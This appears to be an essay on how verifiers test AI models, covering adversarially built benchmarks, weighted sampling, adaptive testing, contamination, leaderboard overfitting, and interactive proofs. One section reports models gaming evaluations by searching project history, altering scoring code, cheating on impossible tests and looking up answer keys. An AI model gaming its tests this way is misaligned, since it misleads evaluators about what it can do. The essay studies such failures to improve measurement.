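A verifier who has some idea where a model goes wrong can find failures with far fewer tests than random sampling would require. Suppose a domain has 10,000 questions about household cleaners, and the model wrongly calls a dangerous mixture safe in 100 of them. A chemist suspects that the model fails more often when a question uses brand names instead of chemical names. She is right. Only 500 questions use brand names, but they include 80 of the 100 failures.

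A random question exposes a failure 1% of the time, and a brand-name question 16% of the time. Twenty random questions have an 18% chance of exposing at least one failure, compared with 97% for twenty brand-name questions. The chemist needs about 300 random questions or 18 brand-name ones for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

If the maker claimed that the model never makes this mistake, one failure refutes the claim, however the chemist found it. But her results would greatly overstate how often the model fails, showing a failure rate of about 16% when the true rate is 1%. If her hunch were wrong, she would instead underestimate the rate, because however many questions she asked about brand names, she would learn nothing about the other 9,500 questions.

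### A test made of questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, built by looking for questions that AI models got wrong. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and they had to try each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers chose the final set from those.

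On the finished exam, o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o 2.7%. These scores probably understate the share of expert-level questions the models could answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low "partially by design". About four-fifths of the attempts failed the check, so the same models would probably have done much better on a random sample of what the experts first wrote. The scores were above zero partly because a model's answers vary, so a model could later correctly answer a question it had failed during the check.

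The filter doesn't fully explain the low scores. Grok 2, which took no part in the check, scored only 3.0%, so the questions were hard for other models of that generation too. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Such a large increase is strong evidence of progress, but 66 points is not a clean measure of it, because the early models took the exam without tools and contributors had picked the questions to defeat them. High scores are also hard to interpret because experts in the organisers' last audit disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers, even after the question writers had a chance to respond.

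The questions a filter removes depend on the model used to filter them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine publishes for testing would-be appeal-court judges. A model can answer some of them from the options alone, apparently because only one option sounds like real law. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. With the question still hidden, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128, which is worse than guessing, but GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 52%. A verifier who relied on Haiku to certify the set would have been badly wrong about the stronger model.

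### Should people write tests to fool a model?

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people tried to write examples that a particular model would get wrong, and other people checked that the examples were fair. Models were routinely passing estimates of human performance on newer benchmarks within a few years, yet they still failed on simple examples written to challenge them. The researchers argued that when a system does something critical, its worst-case performance matters more than its average. On the first four tasks, people fooled the models with between 33% and 44% of their examples. One of those tasks was sentiment analysis, which some researchers considered solved.

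Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken but thought that building tests from one model's failures was the wrong way to fix them. Such a test leaves out whatever that model does well, even if the task depends on it. It can also favor a model for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 100 questions, with 10 failures in common. On a test made of A's 20 failures, A scores zero and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the original 100.

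Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models, one at a time, to filter the easy examples out of existing tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built from the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since a handful of questions can reorder scores that fall within a ten-point range. More worryingly, the filters kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison came to depend on the most disputable answers.

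The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Kiela and colleagues conceded that they could not account for models that didn't exist yet, suggested using several different models as targets, and recommended testing on ordinary examples as well. Bowman and Dahl were happy to have occasional adversarial competitions alongside a conventional benchmark. Using both kinds of test seems right to me as a practical rule, but only if the results stay separate, because an average wouldn't show how a model did on either.

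### Correcting for how the verifier chose

A verifier can look for failures and still measure a rate, as long as it picks cases partly at random and records the chance that each one had of selection. It then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. If case i had a chance πᵢ of selection from N cases, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the tested cases that the model failed.

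Suppose a verifier has 1,000 tasks and suspects that 100 of them are hard for the model. The model would fail 50 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so its true failure rate is 9.5%. The verifier draws 20 tasks at random from each group and sees, on average, 10 failures among the suspect tasks and one among the rest. The raw failure rate is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%. But each suspect task had a 1 in 5 chance of selection and each of the others had a 1 in 45 chance, so each failure in the sample represents 5 failures in the first group or 45 in the second. The estimated total is 10 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 95 failures, or 9.5% of the 1,000 tasks.

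Finding failures and measuring a rate call for different choices, even with this correction:

| How the verifier spends 40 tests | Failures found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| All on suspect tasks | 20 | no estimate possible |
| 20 suspect, 20 other | 11 | 4.5 points |
| 8 suspect, 32 other | 5.6 | 3.8 points |
| Random draw from all 1,000 | 3.8 | 4.5 points |

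The third split is close to the best for measuring the rate, and about as precise as 56 random tests. The even split finds twice as many failures but measures the rate no better than a random draw.

Weighting fails if some cases had no chance of selection, as the first row shows. Humanity's Last Exam excluded the questions that models answered correctly during the check, and the remaining questions can't represent them. Weighting therefore can't turn a score on the exam into a success rate on expert questions in general.

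Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, turned this kind of weighting into a procedure for choosing tests one at a time. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The procedure then draws the next case at random, with likely errors getting a higher chance, and a person supplies the correct answer. With N cases in the pool and M tests in all, the m-th result gets the weight

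v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the chance that the procedure gave that case. If every remaining case was equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. Early in a small test from a large pool, a case with twice the ordinary chance gets a weight of about a half.

The method needed about a quarter as many labelled cases as random sampling to reach the same precision on simpler image-recognition tests, and about half as many on a harder one. The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate's predictions are poor, because the weights depend only on the probabilities actually used to select the cases. If the draw is fair and the model is fixed, an untrusted maker who misleads the surrogate could make the estimate noisier but couldn't bias it in a chosen direction.

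The noise can be serious, though. In one experiment, choosing test cases by the tested model's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, cut the computation enough to make the method practical for language models. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two weighted versions did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. If the surrogate predicts that a question is easy and the model fails it, that one failure gets a huge weight. Liu and colleagues instead sorted questions into groups by how much a smaller model's answers varied over ten attempts, and sampled at random within each group. This saved 22.9% of the expert labelling on average, which is helpful but much less than the earlier savings.

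### Tests that choose the next question from earlier answers

Adaptive tests, which schools and licensing bodies have long used for people, go further by choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a simple version. Each question has a difficulty β, taken from earlier results, and the test keeps a running estimate θ of the model's ability. The predicted chance of a right answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). The information gained from a question is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly and 0.09 when it has a 90% chance. The test selects the most informative question, updates θ after the answer, and repeats.

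*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system that estimates each question's difficulty from the results of more than 3,000 models. To test a model, it picks each question at random from the five most informative and stops once its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it used an average of 41 questions instead of about 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by an average of 0.157, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3.

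When a test gives stronger models harder questions, the share of right answers means little. The ability estimate corrects for the difference in difficulty only if questions that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new one. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that methods relying on past results can lose their advantage when models improve a lot. They also recommend keeping complete logs, since two models may answer almost entirely different questions.

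### The setup is part of the test

The verifier also chooses the software, tools and number of attempts, which can matter as much as the questions. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player has to work out the rules of small interactive games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, chooses both the games and the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a rerun in which the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

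ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score.

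In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup. Comparing 100% with 79% would make OpenAI's model look well ahead, but in the standard setup it was about nine points behind. The adapted score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games with the right software. The standard scores are better for comparing models, although a shared setup can still suit one model more than another.

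An outside verifier may be worse than the maker at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. When other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

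A maker that wants a high score has a reason to point out weak elicitation, as OpenAI did. When a maker claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous, it has no such reason, so verifiers need to put more effort into elicitation themselves.

### When the model finds the answers

A generous setup can cause the opposite error. NIST lists several cases of models exploiting loopholes in tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, some found information about the project's later state by searching its history. Others altered the code that scored their work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, so that any pass would reveal cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

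Models with web search can also look up a published answer key. Many benchmarks are hosted on the website Hugging Face. When Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked the site, performance dropped by about 15% on the roughly 3% of questions where the model had found the dataset. The effect on the overall score was small, but a high score with search is still harder to interpret when the questions are public, as most of those in Humanity's Last Exam are.

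NIST argues that measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule. That seems right, and it puts much of the burden on the verifier, who has to close loopholes and read records of what the model did. Blocking the internet altogether is a crude remedy because the test would then understate what a model can do when it has internet access.

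### FrontierMath and the verifier's independence

So far the verifier has been honest and independent, though sometimes mistaken. But independence can be hard to judge from outside, as it was with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write the problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when earlier models had solved about 2%.

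OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft recount that the two organisations agreed to keep this quiet until the release of o3, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI confirmed in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said that its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and admitted that it should have insisted on being open with contributors.

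Epoch AI's technical safeguard was a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do worse on those problems than on the rest. But 50 problems are only enough to detect a large difference. If a model's true success rate is 25% and the rest of the benchmark has about 250 problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. Access to the benchmark can also help a company without memorisation, for example by showing it which kinds of problem to train for.

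In April 2025 Epoch AI ran the released version of o3 itself, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from a more powerful setup, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, and no such evidence has become public.

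Epoch AI did publish a result that was awkward for its funder, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But a reader in December 2024 had no way to know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. To judge that score, readers likewise need to know who ran the test, which problems were used, and who had already seen the solutions.

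### What rules and proposals ask of outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives makers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators to test for severe risks, in addition to the makers' own testing. A maker can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the maker searched properly and could not find a suitable evaluator. The code also calls for testing that draws out a model's capabilities as fully as a realistic misuser could.

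These provisions mostly cover who runs the tests. They let the maker appoint the evaluator, and they do not require that the individual cases be chosen at random or by a neutral party. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business may hesitate to choose the most damaging cases.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would give outside auditors secure access to information that companies don't publish. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Access to a company's internal results would help auditors choose tests, because they could see where the model has failed before and which tests the company left out of its announcement.

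## What happens when the same tests are used many times?

Tests drawn fairly at random are independent of the model only the first time they are used. If a company sees its model's score, changes the model and runs the same tests again, the first score has influenced the changed model. The tests are then no longer independent of the model, even if nobody at the company has read any of the questions.

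Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, and each would get 60% of all possible questions right. On a test of 1,000 questions, one happens to score 61.5% and the other 59%. The developer keeps the first, builds two new versions from it, keeps the one that scores higher on the same test, and repeats this for months. Each version kept wins partly because it happens to suit these questions, and the versions built from it retain some of that advantage. The score can keep rising while the model gets no better at answering new questions. Choosing each new model based on results from the same test cases is called adaptive reuse. It can inflate a score much more than testing many variants once and reporting the best, because the chance gains accumulate from round to round.

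### Climbing a leaderboard by tossing coins

In contests on the website Kaggle, entrants submit answers to a hidden test, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how someone could climb such a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. In a slightly stronger version of their attack, on a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions, the entrant does the following:

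1. Fill in 500 answer sheets by tossing coins, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. A sheet that scored 48.7% would now score 51.3%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 500 sheets now give, and submit the result.

A random sheet gets about 1,000 questions right, but on average it misses that number by about 18 in one direction or the other. After the reversals, the average sheet has about 1,018 right answers, or 50.9%. One such sheet is almost useless as a guide to the answers. But the sheets make their mistakes independently, so a vote among 500 of them is considerably better. With k sheets and n questions, the final public score is about

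Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Here √(500/2,000) is 0.5, and Φ(0.4) is about 65.5%. On new questions the vote is still right only half the time, because the scores contained no information about them.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
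| 100 | 52.8% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 500 | 53.4% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 53.8% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, which gives a score of about 61% after 500 submissions. They simulated a contest with 12,000 answers and used 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The vote scored well above half on those 4,000 but stayed at about half on the other 8,000.

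If the leaderboard shows exact scores, an entrant can use an even simpler attack. Changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score goes up or down reveals the whole answer key after about 2,000 submissions. Rounding the scores to the nearest percent doesn't stop this, because the entrant can first change answers until one more right answer would raise the rounded score. From there, each single change again shows whether the original answer was right. Rounding doesn't stop the majority vote either, because the entrant can ignore every sheet that rounds to 50% and still reach about 67% with the rest.

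In the majority-vote attack, the 500 random sheets could all have been prepared before the contest opened, and only the last submission depended on earlier scores. A single round of adaptation is therefore enough to break the usual statistical guarantees, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

### How fast the error grows

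Dwork and colleagues asked how many scores an organiser can give out from one test set before the scores become unreliable. The answer depends on whether developers choose all their models in advance, and on whether the organiser reports exact scores. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares the possibilities. Here n is the number of test cases and k is the number of evaluations, each of which scores one model on the whole set. The last column of the table below ignores smaller factors.

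| Evaluations | Largest error grows like | Increase in test cases needed to go from 100 evaluations to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | √(log k / n) | 2 times |
| Adaptive, exact scores | √(k/n) | 100 times |
| Adaptive, scores with added noise | k^(1/4) / √n | 10 times |

The first row is selective reporting, where the thousandth variant adds very little to the inflation. The guarantee in the second row is no better than if the organiser had split the test set into k pieces and used a fresh piece for each model. The third row is Bassily and colleagues' improvement on the original result, whose error was about k^(1/5) / n^(2/5).

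Making scores less accurate can make them more reliable, because the coin-tossing attack depends on very small differences between scores. On 2,000 questions, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the organiser adds noise with a standard deviation of five points, the attacker often reverses the wrong sheets, and the final vote gets only about 53% of the public questions right instead of 65.5%. The noise also makes it harder for honest developers to tell whether a change made their model two points better.

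Adding noise to the scores is a technique from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. Here the individuals are test cases. With enough noise, replacing any single case would barely change how likely developers are to see any given set of scores, so they can't fit their models closely to particular cases.

### A test set that speaks up only when needed

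In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned this into a practical method, the reusable holdout. A holdout is a set of test cases that developers keep out of training. With each new model, the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, for example within about four percentage points, report the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees with it.
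3. If they are further apart, report the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The method also adds noise to the cut-off in step 2 so that developers can't work out exactly where it is. Most evaluations reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so the organiser can allow a huge number of them. The budget limits only how many times a model's scores on the training data and the holdout differ noticeably. According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of test cases.

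The researchers tested the method on 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes, so no attribute could truly predict the label. They split the examples equally into training data and a holdout. An analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into one classifier. Its estimated accuracy was over 63% on the ordinary holdout and close to 50% on the reusable holdout. The true accuracy was 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did help predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

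Suppose an organiser wants 95% confidence that every score is within five percentage points of the truth, for 100 models and a budget of ten corrections. The formula in the paper's proof then requires about 55 million test cases. By a standard calculation, drawing a fresh test for each model would take about 166,000 cases in total. The experiment suggests that the method can work with far fewer cases than the proof requires, but an organiser who relied on that would have no guarantee against a determined attacker.

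In the theorem, the first estimate doesn't have to come from training data, so an AI's maker could submit its own estimate of the model's score. The verifier could then confirm the estimate or, if it was clearly wrong, correct it.

### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler and suits a leaderboard that shows only each entrant's best score:

1. Keep the entrant's best published score so far.
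2. Score the new submission privately.
3. If it beats the best score by more than a set step, such as one percentage point, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a step of one point, an entrant's score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions they make. In the coin-tossing attack, the best of 500 random sheets scores about 53.4%, so the entrant would see only a few new scores and have almost nothing to base the vote on.

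For k submissions and n test cases, the worst-case error of the Ladder scales with the cube root of log(kn)/n. Extra submissions therefore add very little error, but the guarantee requires a large test set even when there are few submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an error of one percentage point takes about a million test cases, which most contests don't have. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the error with a randomised version, which needs about 100,000 test cases by the same rough calculation.

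Blum and Hardt also developed a version that automatically sets the step from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder did no harm there, but the original leaderboard had little overfitting (fitting a model to the accidents of one set of cases) for it to prevent.

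Entrants can still get round the Ladder. Someone with unlimited accounts can use a new one for each random sheet and see every score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs only one account. The entrant tries models with one variable each and notes which variable caused the last jump in the published score. They keep that variable, then try adding each of the others, and repeat. In a test on shuffled data with nothing to learn, this produced a model that strongly overfitted the public leaderboard.

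### The limit near n² evaluations

Better methods can't make a test set reusable indefinitely. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can use n test cases to give accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptively chosen evaluations. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n². Adding noise already allows nearly n², so there is little room for improvement. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

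The proofs use a technique for catching film pirates. A distributor can put a different hidden pattern in each customer's copy to trace a pirated copy to whoever leaked it. In the proofs, an attacker designs evaluations and gradually learns from the answers which cases are in the hidden test set. Once the attacker has identified nearly all of them, it can ask about a property that is common in those cases and rare elsewhere, and an answer based on the test set will be badly wrong.

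This limit applies to the worst case, in which the attacker knows the whole domain and designs every evaluation to cause errors. Lowering the accuracy requirement doesn't help much, since Steinke and Ullman show that the limit holds even if the organiser has to be right on only somewhat more than half of the evaluations. The Ladder avoids the limit by guaranteeing accuracy only for the best model so far, while the reusable holdout stops giving answers once its budget is used up.

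### Older image benchmarks held up surprisingly well

Adaptive reuse seems to have done less damage to the image-recognition benchmarks of the 2010s than theory predicts. In theory, they should have become worthless, because researchers tested thousands of models on the same few sets of pictures. By one count, more than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet, a larger set, was central to the field for nearly a decade.

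*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which the researchers built by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test, but their ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point of improvement on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test, some of those gains should have disappeared. The researchers concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because of adaptive reuse.

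*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) looked at more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Entrants could check their progress against a public leaderboard many times, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. The study compared the public and final rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that such comparisons frequently revealed substantial overfitting, citing individual contests and discussions on Kaggle's forums. The larger study is better evidence of what usually happens, though some contests clearly had the problem.

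Kaggle's entrants also had a good reason not to optimize for the public score, because the prize depended on the final test. A company that wants to advertise a benchmark score has no such reason, so the Kaggle results offer only limited reassurance about AI makers.

Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work. They also noticed that the best submissions in the photo contest tended to fail on the same examples. If competing models are that similar, a hundred of them have far fewer than a hundred independent chances to score well by luck.

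Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, offer a mathematical explanation. A test with many possible labels is harder to exploit than a yes-or-no test. With m labels, they prove that the worst-case error is at most about the larger of √(k log n / (mn)) and k/n, again ignoring smaller factors. ImageNet has 1,000 labels and a commonly used test set of 50,000 images. For 500 evaluations, the formula gives an error of around one percentage point, compared with around ten for a yes-or-no test of the same size. This may be part of the reason ImageNet results held up under repeated testing, but it can't explain why results also held up in contests with only two labels.

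Hardt discusses later replications in a 2025 essay, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Models that rank highly on ImageNet also tend to rank highly on other image datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, which was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But the accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The rankings are therefore decent evidence that one image model is better than another, but checking a claim that a model gets 90% of images right requires new tests.

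### What language models changed

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field still made real progress. He is less optimistic about how well this works for language models in both the essay and his 2026 book of the same title. Quanta Magazine reported in its introduction to an October 2026 interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, that he considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

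The biggest change is in the training data. An ImageNet model learned from a known set of training images, whereas language models learn from huge collections of web pages that may include the test questions, the answers or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can leak much more information than scores do. A score on 2,000 yes-or-no questions has 2,001 possible values, so it reveals at most about 11 bits. The answer key can contain 2,000 bits, and a model might learn all of it from a single web page. Noise and the Ladder can't prevent this, because the information never passes through the leaderboard.

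A maker can also prepare a model for a test by training it on thousands of similar questions, without using the actual ones. This may teach the model something useful, but it makes comparisons with other models misleading. If model A scores 72% on a law exam after this kind of training and model B scores 68% without it, B might still be the better model.

Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice before the test. If further training on the same set of law questions brings A to 73% and B to 79%, then A led only because it was better prepared. The title of a 2026 conference paper from his group states the claimed benefit: *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. This seems a good way to decide which model to adapt for a particular job. But customers usually buy the model as it is, and for them the original scores of 72% and 68% may be the relevant comparison. The method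 also requires being able to train the model, which makers don't always allow, and extra practice won't make a model forget test questions it has already memorised.

Rankings have also become less stable because makers now combine results from many tasks into one overall ranking. According to Hardt's essay, adding a few weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the best models. The reassuring results from image recognition therefore can't be assumed to hold for language models.

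### Private tests and new tests

Keeping the questions private reduces contamination, but it doesn't make a test set safe to use forever. If a verifier tests a model over the internet, the questions pass through the maker's servers. A maker that receives a score after every attempt can also adapt to questions it has never seen, as the coin-tosser did.

Kaggle's arrangement deals with the second problem because entrants get no feedback from the final test until the contest is over. An AI verifier could do the same by giving a maker one test for development and using another only once, after the maker has finalized its model. However, dividing a bank of questions into single-use tests makes each result less precise. For a success rate near 50%, a test of 10,000 questions has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but if the verifier divides those questions into 20 tests of 500, each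 has a margin of about 4.5 points.

A verifier can also keep writing new questions. Questions about future events are especially hard to leak because nobody knows the answers yet. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems finished building the forecasting model OpenForecaster 8B before running a held-out test that covered May to August 2025. But this approach suits forecasting much better than a subject like chemistry.

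New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. Scores fell by more than ten points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, even though the researchers had tried to reproduce the original. If a language model scores 80% on last year's test and 60% on this year's, the drop alone doesn't prove contamination. Testing an older model whose training ended before last year's test was published would help. If that model's score drops by 12 points, the new test is probably harder, which leaves eight points of the newer model's drop to explain. This comparison is rough, because a change in difficulty may affect strong and weak models differently.

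Someone also has to supply the right answers, which gets harder as models surpass the people who write the tests. Using another model as the judge saves only some of this work. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Some proposals repeat Dynabench's kind of data collection in a cycle where developers train new models on the questions that earlier models got wrong, and people then look for new failures. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group reports a proof that progress in such a cycle can stall after a few rounds. A verifier that only wants to measure models could avoid this problem by drawing each new test from the same domain in the same way, regardless of what the previous models got wrong.

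## How can a weaker verifier hold a stronger prover to its claim?

A verifier can sometimes test a model on questions that the verifier couldn't answer itself. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. In the best-known example, the verifier secretly chooses each answer before building a question around it, so it can check the prover's replies.

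### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic. This is obvious from a drawing, but it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic when they have thousands of points and are given only as lists of which points are joined.

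A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. To show that they aren't, it would have to rule out every relabelling, and even 20 points have about 2.4 billion billion of them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof at a time when nobody knew a short written one that worked for every pair of graphs:

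1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this with fresh coin tosses, and the verifier accepts only if the prover is right every time.

If the graphs are different, a capable prover is always right, so completeness is 100%. If they are the same up to relabelling, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover is right half the time, however much computing power it has. After 20 rounds, the soundness error is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

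A dishonest prover could appear to factor a large number by choosing the factors first and multiplying them. The test is fair if the verifier chooses the factors instead. For example, a sceptic could multiply two large random primes and ask a quantum computer's owner for the factors.

### If the prover can predict the coin

The graph test depends entirely on the coin. A prover that knows the coin tosses, or chooses them, answers correctly every time even if the two graphs are identical. Partial knowledge also does a lot of damage:

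| Chance that the prover guesses each coin correctly | Chance of passing 20 rounds when the graphs are the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 60% | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 75% | about 1 in 315 |
| 90% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% |

The prover might get this knowledge from a biased coin or from a careless shuffle that leaves some labels in place.

A verifier that uses no randomness gains nothing by asking questions, because the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary proof. Goldreich and colleagues also note that some risk of error is unavoidable, because a verifier that never accepted a false claim could check only what a written proof can establish.

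A verifier that can flip coins can check far more. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) recount in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins some board games under perfect play.

### Why the coins don't always have to be secret

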